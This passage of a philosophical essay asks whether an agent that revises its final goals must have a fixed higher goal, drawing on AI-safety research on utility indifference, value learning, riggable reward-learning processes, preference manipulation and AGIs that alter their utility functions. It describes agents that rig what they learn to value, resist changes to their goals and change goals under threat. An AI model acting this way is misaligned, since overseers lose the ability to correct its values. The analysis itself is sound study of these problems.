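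The inquiring and opportunistic agents agree on the value of every plan that leaves the signal alone, but differ on the value of tampering with it and of knowing it early. If the signal were revealed before they chose a tool, either agent could choose the right one every time and expect 10.5, the average of 10 and 11. This early knowledge is worth 4.5 to the inquiring agent, which can otherwise expect only 6. It is worth only 0.5 to the opportunistic agent, which can already get 10 by tampering with the signal.

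An agent can also foresee a change of goal and still act like the unsuspecting agent. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, designs one that neither resists nor encourages changes to its values. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, its score becomes

*v* − E(*v* if the change happens) + E(*u* if the change does not happen)

plus a constant from earlier changes. The subtracted term cancels whatever the agent could expect to gain from having the new goal, and the added term pays it what it could have expected from keeping the old one. Suppose such an agent holds tool A when the signal gives B. It gets 0 for project B, loses the 0 that it could expect there and receives the 10 that it would have earned on A. If it holds tool B, it gets 11, loses 11 and receives nothing. So it takes tool A and leaves the signal alone, although it knows that the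 signal is coming.

Armstrong calls the whole arrangement a meta utility function. Its formula cancels any advantage that one future goal might have over another, so it doesn't guide the agent towards any of them. A defender might still call it a fixed higher goal, because the formula never changes. Armstrong points out that such an agent would sacrifice anything it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values. He regards this as a consequence of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

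### Revision as learning about one target

The inquiring agent resembles a design by the researcher Daniel Dewey. In his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value", as the LessWrong reference entry *value learning* recounts, he argued that an agent that simply maximizes reward may come to pursue something other than what people value. He proposed a *value learner*, which begins with a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each is in the light of what has happened. With *h* for a complete history and *U* for a utility function in the pool, the value of an action *a* is

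Σₕ P(*h* | past, *a*) · Σ_U P(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*)

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. P(*h* | past, *a*) is the probability that *h* will be the whole history, given what has happened so far and that the agent now does *a*. P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right function, given that history. The agent looks through every possible future, as a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains, and weights each one both by how likely the action is to bring it about and by the utility functions that the agent would then hold probable.

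If the inquiring agent chooses the general tool, two histories are equally likely. By the end of one it is sure that A was worth doing, and by the end of the other it is sure that B was. It scores 6 either way, so the formula gives ½ · 6 + ½ · 6 = 6. The agent changes its opinion about which utility function is right, but not the rule P(*U* | *h*) or its aim of doing well by the right function. If every mind that revises its goals were like this, goal revision would be a kind of learning, so the redescription objection would be correct and informative.

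But the formula also fits the opportunistic agent. The difference is the value of P(*U* | *h*) for histories in which the agent fixed the signal at B. If it is ½ for each project, the agent learns nothing by fixing the signal, and the general tool is best. If it is 1 for project B, paying to fix the signal makes B the right project, and the best plan is to do so.

Armstrong's paper shows how easily a value learner can go wrong here. An agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it asks and follows the answer, the correct expected value is ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an even chance of being right and so an expected value of 1.5. It should therefore ask. But suppose the designer makes the agent judge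 its future actions by its present, divided values. A cake baked on instruction then counts as ½ and three deaths as 1½, so asking has an expected value of 1, and the agent prefers not to ask. Like the protective agent, it resists a change because it evaluates the future by its current values.

Correcting this mistake is not enough. Suppose the agent can already predict that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays divided and can score 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids asking even though it knows the answer. A consistent learner of facts could not be in this position, because it would already believe whatever it knew the evidence would show.

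Armstrong therefore requires that an agent's present probability for each utility function equal the probability it expects to have later, whatever it does. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". He adds a stronger condition, that the equality also hold given any particular fact. Suppose an agent knows it will be told that the right act is whichever turns out to be harder. The message favours neither cakes nor deaths in advance, but without the stronger condition the agent would still have a motive to avoid hearing it. An agent that meets the stronger condition will seek information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong admits that it is unclear how to build one, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

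Later work supports the idea that agents that treat revision as a kind of inquiry should welcome it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends a standard framework for decision theory to agents that are unsure about their own values. It proves that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This is a counterpart of the familiar result about gathering facts before a decision, and it explains why an agent might let a friend take it to a recital. The result does not establish which changes are refinements, and some are not, since a change in tastes caused by a blow to the head does not teach someone what is worth doing.

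### Learning that the agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define the difference between the inquiring and opportunistic agents precisely. They study agents that learn what to maximize while already acting on what they have learned. Their reward functions are utility functions over histories, and a *learning process* gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history, as Dewey's P(*U* | *h*) does.

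One example is a child who asks one parent what career to follow and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor's. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the process is *uninfluenceable*. This means that the world determines how probable each reward function is, and the child's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in. With μ for a possible world and η for the probabilities of reward functions within each world, the condition is that some η exists for which

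P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ η(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*)

for every reward function *R* and every complete history *h*.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask, as the opportunistic agent chooses its project. A process is *unriggable* if, at every point in the history, the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent may end up with is the same for every policy. Here that average depends on the policy, since it is the banker's function if the child asks its mother and the doctor's if it asks its father.

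Armstrong and colleagues also describe a case that is influenceable but not riggable. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The two careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot shift the average. But no η fits this case. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of banking, though for all it knows it is in this world, so η would have to make banking right here. By the same reasoning about a child who hears "doctor" from its father, η would also have to make medicine right here, which is a contradiction.

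An agent can exploit a process of this kind. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of being rewarded for a White win is ½ whether or not the agent swaps. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses. Armstrong's earlier condition rules this out because it must hold given any fact, and given that the coin will land heads, the swap is certain to change the reward function.

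According to the paper's abstract, every unriggable process is also uninfluenceable if the set of possible environments is large enough. The theorem is more limited. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process, perhaps over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward function after every complete history. The original process need not be uninfluenceable. In the case of the independent parents, the four combinations of answers already include every deterministic environment, yet the child's process is still influenceable.

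The substitute process for the independent parents has a curious target. In the world where both would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. Where both would say "doctor", it is the reverse. Where they disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from its mother gives equal probability to agreement on banking and to disagreement, and the average of the two functions is

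½ · (1.5 *R*_B − 0.5 *R*_D) + ½ · (0.5 *R*_B + 0.5 *R*_D) = *R*_B

which is just the banker's function. Two processes with the same averages give every policy the same value, so they lead to the same best behaviour. A defender of the redescription objection can therefore describe any agent that does best by an unriggable process as learning about a target that the world has settled. The target may be one that nobody would recognize, such as one and a half bankers minus half a doctor.

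A riggable process can lead an agent to act against all its possible goals. Suppose that asking the mother, who will say "banker", lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father scores 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's function, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that does best by an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss of this kind. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if the agent would accept such a loss under some relabelling of the reward functions, in which a mixture of two functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements. A riggable process may therefore cause no such loss with its original reward functions.

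They tested simple learning agents on a small grid, with the father one step to the west, the mother two steps to the east, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each step cost 0.1. They treated the answer the mother would give as correct and compared each agent with one whose goal was fixed by that answer. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the riggable agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money and scored 9.5. The comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither of them. It remained half committed to banking and took the money, which scored 4.9 by its own reward function but −0.1 by the correct one. The comparison agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

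The comparison agent bases its goal on what would have happened if it had followed some default policy. For example, "maximize the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" is highly riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. Changing the goal to "maximize the reward that someone would have written there if we had not turned you on" prevents this, because the agent learns nothing about that reward by writing in the envelope.

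In one sense, all these agents have a fixed higher function. For any learning process, one can assign to each history the average of the rewards that the candidate functions give it, weighted by their probabilities after that history. An agent that does best by the standard of the learning process maximizes this function, whether or not the process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues remark that one cannot tell from the function whether the process is riggable. So a defender who calls this function the child's fixed goal has not yet said whether the child found out what to do with its life or influenced the learning process to get the answer it wanted.

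### Objectives that score goals

The opportunistic agent has a meta-goal, because it ranks the goals it might have by how well it would achieve them. Other meta-goals give different rankings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for an AI system that serves a person whose preferences may change. The paper is about how a machine should treat people, but several of its objectives correspond to ways an agent might treat its own future goals.

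In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at 100. If the system scores everything by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone, much as the protective agent keeps to project A. If it uses his final preferences, it converts him even with only one step left. If it scores each moment by the preferences he has at that moment, it converts him whenever there are three or more steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss.

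Acting on someone's initial preferences can still change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though he would not enjoy it. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one, and he will then hate being a poet. Likewise, an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have reason to do something that will make it lose that goal.

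Carroll and colleagues represent each objective as a utility function over whole sequences of states, actions and preferences. Once someone chooses such a function, the problem has a single fixed objective and the ordinary methods apply. But the way Bob's preferences change doesn't determine which function to choose, even if the description of the state includes his preferences. The same mathematical structure can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. So a defender of the redescription cannot infer from Bob's change of preferences which fixed higher goal he was pursuing, or that he was pursuing one.

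A meta-goal explains more when it is possible to say in advance which goals it favours. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes one that is meant to account for curiosity, art and science. The agent records everything it observes and does, and a *compressor* looks for regularities that allow a shorter record. Newton's law of gravity, for example, makes it possible to describe many falling apples in few words. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

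reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the length of the compressed record. Both compressors have to work on the same history, since otherwise a longer life would look like worse compression. The agent then chooses actions so as to maximize the total reward it expects in future.

If learning a regularity shortens a record from 1,000 bits to 700, the agent's reward is 300. That regularity then brings no further reward. An agent in a dark room soon gets bored because its observations are completely predictable, and an agent in front of a screen of random noise gets bored because there is nothing to learn. The agent is drawn to things it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. These change as it learns, so it takes up and abandons one pursuit after another without changing its objective.

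Perhaps Ruth is like this. At twenty-four she had learned most of what she was going to learn about chess but still had almost everything to learn about the piano. If so, she should lose interest in the piano too when her progress slows, and she should be as open to any other skill she could learn as quickly. If she still enjoys playing the same five pieces just as much after decades, the explanation is probably wrong. Schmidhuber suggests testing the theory by asking people to rate how rewarding they find a task as their predictions improve, to see whether the reward is greatest when learning is fastest and vanishes when it stops.

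Schmidhuber separates the goal of compressing the history from the means of achieving it, as the goal-plus-optimizer model does. He also considers the *Gödel machine*, an agent that can alter itself far more thoroughly than people do. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful according to its utility function. If this function is the total of future compression progress, the machine could change nearly everything about itself, but it would first have to prove that each change, even one to the function, was useful according to the current function. Extensive self-modification is therefore not evidence against the model.

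He thinks curiosity is so generally useful, especially when other rewards are rare, that it is worth building into intelligent systems from the start. He does not claim it is the ultimate purpose of most such systems, many of which have to solve problems for somebody else. A designer who built it in would be using it as a means, but the agent would pursue it for its own sake, alongside whatever other rewards it receives.

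Other researchers have built agents that set themselves explicit goals. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines *autotelic* agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", as agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) lists the parts of such an agent: a probability distribution from which it draws a goal at the start of each training episode, a policy that takes the goal as an input, and a reward function that measures success at the goal. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes such agents in environments that offer no reward. An autotelic agent can choose its goals to form a curriculum from easy to hard.

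Whether an autotelic agent has a fixed higher goal depends on how it chooses its goals. If it draws them at random from an unchanging list, it has only a goal-update rule. If it instead chooses by *learning progress*, preferring the goals at which it is improving fastest, that single standard explains the whole series of goals. For example, over its last hundred attempts, its success rate might have risen from 10% to 30% at opening a drawer and from 90% to 91% at pressing a button, and stayed at 0% at catching a fly. It will practise opening the drawer until that improvement slows down, and then move on to another goal.

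Even then, the agent may not be pursuing learning progress the way Schmidhuber's agent does. Schmidhuber's agent plans for future progress, so it would give up some progress today to get into a room with more to learn in it. An agent that merely picks the goal with the best recent record, and then pursues only that goal, would not make that trade. It might even wreck the room while practising with the drawer. Its designer can judge its changes of goal by how much it learns, and the rule that chooses its goals uses the same measure, but the agent does nothing to secure its future learning.

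Novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores how close a candidate comes to any target and keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier ones. In one sense novelty is then another objective, because the formula for scoring candidates never changes. But a behaviour that scores well today will score badly once there are many like it, so the search has no particular target behaviour, and nobody can describe in advance where it will end up. The candidates themselves need not seek novelty, just as animals need not seek the survival of their genes. Teodorescu and Yuan take a related idea from Stanley and Lehman when they describe an agent's existing skills as stepping stones to new ones.

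Goertzel objects to fixing even the scoring formula. He argues that averaging good and bad scenarios into one number discards what an agent could learn from each, and that the agent might do better to keep both in view and revise its idea of the action or of the reward. In OpenCog, his AI architecture, the system can think about its reward function and refine it, both through deliberate pursuit of goals and through background activity that has no goal. A defender of the redescription could still look for a fixed higher goal in whatever produces the refinements. But if some of them come from activity without a goal, the system has a goal-update rule at its highest level, and it has a fixed higher goal only if Goertzel's two proposed aims, persisting and growing, turn out to steer the refinement.

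## Whether a reasoned change of final goal needs a higher goal

According to the rational version of the redescription objection, if Ruth gave up chess for a reason, that reason must have come from a goal she already had. On this view, she has a higher goal even if nobody, including Ruth, can say what it is or find it in her brain or behaviour. Some writers on AI use closely related reasoning to argue that a rational machine will never change its final goal.

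### The finality argument

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) named this related argument the *finality argument* and set out to refute it. He finds it in the work of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, an early writer on self-improving machines. They assume that a rational agent must have a well-defined final goal, because without one it would do nothing or act arbitrarily. The argument then takes one of two forms.

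According to Bostrom's *argument from defeat*, agents can be expected to guard their goals because a rational agent judges a change of goal by its present final goal, which normally counts against the change. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to.

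The *argument from warrant* is that only a higher-ranking goal could justify changing a final goal, and by definition no goal ranks higher than a final one.

The argument from defeat depends on a prediction about consequences, so it fails wherever giving up a goal is a good way to achieve it. The argument from warrant is meant to hold whatever the consequences, but it works "by definition" only if "final" means highest-ranking. Chess was a final goal for Ruth in a different sense, because she played for the sake of playing. An agent can have several goals of that kind without ranking them.

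The argument from warrant leads to a dilemma when applied to people who have changed their final goals. If Ruth had a reason to leave chess, something she still wants must rank above chess, and that is her real final goal. If nothing ranked above chess, she had no reason to leave it, and the change was arbitrary. The redescription objection applies the first option to everyone who changes for a reason.

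Totschnig also discusses the obvious reply that human beings do reorient their lives, like a woman who gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument answer that evolution left the human mind a muddle of instincts and social influences, so such a woman never had a truly final goal, whereas a properly designed machine would have one. Totschnig thinks some people probably do lack a final goal. But nobody can consistently apply both this answer and the redescription objection to the same person, because the answer implies that she has no fixed final goal and the objection implies that she has one. A defender who wants to use both has to find out which of them fits a given person.

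### How beliefs affect goals

The finality argument assumes that an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs, so the agent can learn any amount about the world without its goals changing. Totschnig's main objection is that a goal depends on the agent's beliefs for both its meaning and its validity.

Totschnig takes the point about meaning from a 2017 essay by the philosopher Steve Petersen, "Superintelligence as Superethical". Suppose a machine aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and is about to use up all the paper in the world and everyone who might clip it. The question is whether the objects it then makes would still be paperclips. If it decides that a paperclip has to be something that could clip paper, it will stop well short of converting the universe. Petersen allows that a designer might avoid the question by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig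 replies that technical terms have the same problem. The definition of a metre uses the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which depend on scientific theories that could turn out to be confused.

Chemists once thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Suppose somebody in 1780 had told a machine to fill a tank with dephlogisticated air. Once the machine learned modern chemistry, it could conclude that there is no such thing and give up, or it could fill the tank with oxygen. The instruction does not determine which it should do. If some fact about its makers' intentions determines this, the machine has been learning about a fixed target, as the inquiring agent did with its projects, and the redescription objection is right about it. If nothing determines it, the machine has to decide what its goal will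 be from now on. Totschnig grants that the goal stays nominally the same in such cases, but replies that nobody could predict what a learning machine would end up doing to pursue it.

Totschnig's argument about validity is more ambitious. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are and what its own goal means. It would know that a goal has force only because of some value or principle it serves, and is otherwise irrelevant. So it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in the light of the values it recognized. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but one can understand a norm without feeling bound by it. A historian can understand why an insult obliged a gentleman to fight a duel without feeling obliged to fight one. Likewise, a machine that makes paperclips could understand that people drop goals they find pointless and still keep its own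 goal.

Totschnig also accepts part of the view he opposes, that a goal needs support from something above it, which he calls a value. If a value is just a higher goal that stays the same, his account is still a goal-plus-optimizer model, with the value as the fixed goal.

### Whether values are a fixed root

In "Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making", a commentary on Totschnig's paper, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) describes a hierarchy of utility functions in which the higher ones adjust the lower ones. An agent might maximize paperclips because doing so serves humanity. When it judges that the world has enough paperclips, it uses the function for serving humanity to select a new function to maximize, and starts making something else. The agent changes its goals for good reasons, but its highest function never changes. Dennis expects Totschnig to say that such an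 agent still lacks full autonomy. She is less sure, since many people who watched it would call it autonomous.

An agent of this kind does have a fixed higher goal. But Dennis also considers values that are not utility functions. Some researchers give machines symbolic rules that constrain their pursuit of goals. One such system, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, can veto a choice of target under the laws of war. Another can make the machine evaluate options it had not considered. A veto removes options without ranking those that remain. If Ruth refused on principle to earn her living by deceiving people, the principle would rule out a career in fraud but would not favour the piano over chess. Such values could stay fixed for ever without explaining why she preferred one permitted career to another. Dennis says researchers mostly use computational values as constraints, not as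 a source of new goals, though she sees no reason in principle why they couldn't be one.

Her own reason for doubting the finality argument is that agents have limited foresight and time. An agent can predict the effects of its actions only with a model that is simpler than the world, so it may take an action that changes its utility function without expecting it to. An agent with limited time may also not look for the best action. Suppose it accepts the first option it finds that is worth at least 8 by its present function. If that option is worth 8.5 and will also rewrite the function, the agent will accept it, even though another option is worth 10 and leaves the function alone. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligent machines will never change their goals. It is a weaker objection to the rational version, because neither agent changes its goal for a reason that favours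 the new one.

Whether the values in Totschnig's argument act as a fixed higher goal depends on where values come from. He argues that we should expect a general AI to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution or its own will. Dennis notes that values are immutable on some of these four accounts and mutable on others.

On the objectivist account, music had value before Ruth noticed it, whether or not she was already pursuing it. This contradicts premise 2 of the rational version, that a consideration can favour a goal only by bearing on something the mind already pursues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a family of views on which the reasons for someone's ultimate ends come from the independent value of those ends. If such a view is true, a mind can have a reason to change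 its final goal without having a higher goal.

A defender may answer that Ruth must at least have wanted to do whatever is valuable, since otherwise the value of music would not have moved her. A parallel problem arises for belief. In an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts two premises but, before drawing the conclusion that follows from them, asks Achilles for a further premise that if they are true, so is the conclusion. Once Achilles has added it, the tortoise asks for another. If every step of reasoning had to appear as one more premise, nobody would ever draw a conclusion, so at some point a thinker simply has to be disposed to draw it. Ruth may similarly be disposed to care about things that strike her as worth caring about, without having a further goal of caring about such things.

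Her behavior may show which description fits her. If she has the further goal, she will probably seek out unfamiliar music and books in case she finds something better. If she only has the disposition, she may never do this, yet still respond to the music when a friend drags her to a recital.

### Ways to revise an end without a higher one

*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites the philosophers Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Several philosophers have tried to describe how reasoning about ends works.

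**Making a vague end specific.** David Wiggins argues in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" that people often begin with an end too vague to act on and have to work out what would count as achieving it. Henry Richardson developed the idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Suppose Ruth has wanted since childhood to do one difficult thing really well, and at sixteen she takes this to mean chess. At the recital it occurs to her that she wants other people to be able to enjoy the difficult thing she does, and chess now seems a poor version of what she was after.

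The vague end does rank above chess, and it has lasted. But the rational version also requires the new goal to serve the higher goal better than the old one did, and the piano does not, since both it and chess are difficult things that one can do really well. Ruth prefers the piano because of how she filled in what the end left open. A defender can reply that she had a determinate end all along, which included enjoyment by others, and discovered it at the recital. This reply would be weaker if the order of her experiences made a lasting difference, because someone learning about a fixed target should end up with much the same view whichever evidence comes first, provided there is enough of it. If an early recital and a late tournament would have left Ruth a contented chess player for life, she was more plausibly deciding what to want than finding out what she already wanted.

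Petersen argues that a superintelligence with complicated goals would have to learn them, which in effect means reasoning about them, largely by making them cohere. Ruth might do the same. Besides chess, she cares about her friends, being useful and working with other people. Chess tournaments take her away from her friends, and her opponents are trying to beat her, not work with her. The piano fits her other ends better, since she can accompany singers and teach children. None of these ends has authority over the rest, and next year she might revise her idea of being useful in light of what she has come to care about in music.

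Coherence does not seem to be Ruth's new higher goal. If she wanted it for its own sake, she could get it by abandoning every end but one, and she would hate to do that. A better candidate is a utility function that is a fixed weighted sum of her ends, on which she gave up chess because it took too much away from the others. That would explain why she plays less, but not why she stopped caring about chess, if she did. With fixed weights, she should miss chess and go back to it if she had a free week with no other claims on her time.

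Petersen also hopes that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own goals and other agents' goals, so that making them all cohere would amount to being ethical. This is harder to accept, because a machine that cares only about paperclips already has perfectly coherent goals, and coherence doesn't require it to consider anyone else's.

**Aspiring to a value.** Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who work to acquire a value they do not yet fully grasp. Her examples include a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate music. The student cannot yet be moved by music as a music lover is, so she may rely on other motives, such as getting a good mark, while knowing that these are not the real point. Callard calls the student's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they are provisional and anticipate a value she will understand better later.

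Ruth's first months at the piano could be like this. She likes her friend's praise, but she is also trying to hear what her teacher hears in a slow movement, and when she can't, she thinks the fault is in her and not in the music. If anything, she judges herself by a standard she is still learning, rather than judging the new goal by her old ones.

Bostrom could treat this like the case of the reluctant parent and say that Ruth had a final wish to come to love music. She may well have had one, but if asked why, she would talk about music, not about some older goal that the wish served. Callard's account is therefore most convincing to people who already think that value can give someone reasons independently of what she wants. The account also fits changes that are not improvements. A recruit to a cult may work just as sincerely to acquire a devotion he does not yet feel, and a critic can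 fairly ask whether he has a reason to change or only believes that he has.

One well-known account of how people choose their ends does involve a higher goal. In his 1994 essay "Choosing Ends", David Schmidtz describes *maieutic* ends (from the Greek word for midwifery), which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. For example, someone who wants to settle on a career achieves that end by taking up a particular career and coming to pursue it for its own sake.

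Suppose Ruth had grown bored with chess by twenty-three and wanted something to devote herself to. This wish existed before she chose the piano and gave her a reason to choose it. It also explains why she would have kept looking if the pianist had fallen ill. It is therefore a real meta-goal, but it does not turn music into a means. Schmidtz distinguishes the reason for adopting an end from the reasons for pursuing it, and Ruth practises a sonata because she loves it, not to have something to practise.

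But this meta-goal is modest. Sailing or mathematics would have satisfied it equally well, so it explains why she took up something but not why she took up music. It gives her no particular reason to guard her love of music once she has it, or to gather resources beyond what the search requires. And a woman who was happy with chess until the recital began does not seem to have had this meta-goal.

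### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

On the argument from defeat, Ruth would be irrational if she simply let chess go. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for reasons). Writers who expect every superintelligence to guard its goals rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusion to hold whatever the goals are. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality allows an agent to abandon a goal, because an agent that does so never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

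One of the paper's examples, which a critic simplified in a LessWrong discussion, is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all that day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, and it stays half painted. According to the paper, she never had the goal while neglecting the means to it.

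The critic replies that Marian neglected the means on the first day. She still wanted the wall blue and knew that it would not be blue unless she kept wanting it, yet she decided not to press the button. The paper calls this the delay objection. It answers that means-rationality normally forbids agents to leave themselves without the means they will need later, but not when the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only after the goal has gone. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, so Marian was already irrational before anything failed.

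The critic seems right about Marian, if what she wanted on the first day was a blue wall on the second. But some desires are conditional on their own persistence, as Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone who wants to swim this afternoon normally wants to swim if she still feels like it by then. She loses nothing if the wish has passed by lunchtime, and has no reason to take a pill to keep it going. If Ruth wanted to play chess well for as long as she cared about chess, she was not irrational to give up that goal. If she wanted to be a grandmaster at forty even if she no longer cared about it by then, she had a reason to refuse the recital.

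A commenter in the same discussion similarly distinguished an agent that judges its whole future by its present values, like the protective agent, from one that judges each day by the values it has on that day, like the opportunistic agent. The commenter objected that the opportunistic kind would rather change its values to something very easy to satisfy, and that nobody has found a satisfactory formula for an agent that is indifferent to having its goals changed. Armstrong's design comes close to one. Southan replied that the paper concerns only whether agents would be irrational to change their goals, and does not predict that they will.

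He also accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. So the paper weakens a claim about what rational agents must do, but is compatible with an argument about what they will probably do.

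This matters less to the rational version than it first appears to. If Southan and his co-authors are right, a mind can drop a final goal without being irrational and without having a higher goal. But being permitted to change a goal doesn't give a mind a reason to change it, and the rational version is only about changes made for a reason. Someone who lets chess lapse in this way has taken the second option in the dilemma, and the paper adds only that this option is less objectionable than the finality argument suggests.

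### When the old goal recommends the change

Sometimes a goal gives an agent a reason to abandon that goal. Bostrom's promise-keeping agent was one example. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) works out many such cases.

In one example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Good treatment is worth 10 to the AGI, and giving the reward would lower its utility by 3. Once Alice has treated it well, the AGI does better by withholding the reward, since 10 is more than 7. Alice foresees this and treats it badly, so it gets 0. Now suppose the AGI visibly alters its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5. Breaking the promise would then leave it with 5 and keeping the promise with 7, so Alice can trust it. It ends up with 7 by both its old function and its new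 one.

Miller and his co-authors ask why, in such cases, an agent doesn't adopt the new behaviour and keep its old utility function, if the behaviour does better by that function. They answer that other agents respond to the function itself. They imagine a villain who will destroy everything the agent values unless its utility function changes, and who has a brain scanner, so pretending would not help. An agent will therefore normally change its function only if it expects to do better by the old one, cares how others treat it, and has a function that others can at least partly observe. The change can be quite perverse. For example, a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that the enemies will manufacture them to hurt it.

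These are reasoned changes of a final goal, and premise 2 is true of them because the reason for each change comes from something the agent already pursues. But the agent does not need a *higher* goal, because the reason comes from the old final goal, which then disappears or survives as one part of the new function.

In another case from the paper, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its function to give half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its function. The numbers are invented, but they follow the paper's story.

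| Situation | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by the original paperclip function | Value by the shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| War with the third AGI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Surrender to the third AGI | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The paperclip maximizer joins the alliance because its original function values joining at 150 and staying out at 100. It later surrenders because the alliance's shared function values surrender at 200 and war at 60, and it ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It has a good reason for each change by the function it has at the time. But no single goal recommends both changes, because the original function ranks war above surrender, and the agent acquires the shared function only by joining the alliance.

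Even if every reasoned change of goal depends on some goal the mind already has, it does not follow, as the rational version claims, that one goal lies behind all the changes. Every person has a mother, but no woman is the mother of everyone. In the argument, each change is justified by a higher goal, and this regress has to stop somewhere. But the paperclip maximizer justifies each change by the goal it had at the time, so the chain of justifications goes back to the goal it started with, which it later gave up.

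Being highest does not by itself make a goal a better place for the chain of reasons to end, either. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz considers the thought that a murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill that person. If that is right, placing another goal above chess does not yet give Ruth a reason to leave chess, since the other goal must itself be worth pursuing. If a goal can supply reasons without any support, lower goals presumably can too, and several of them together can give her a reason to revise one.

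Miller and his co-authors suggest that when the paperclip maximizer joined the alliance, it should also have made itself unwilling to accept any later change that its original function would count as a loss. It would then have refused to surrender. An agent with this safeguard has something like the fixed higher goal that the redescription objection attributes to every mind, because its original function constrains every later change. An agent without the safeguard can have a reason for every change it makes and still have no such goal.

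## Behavioural goals and structural goals

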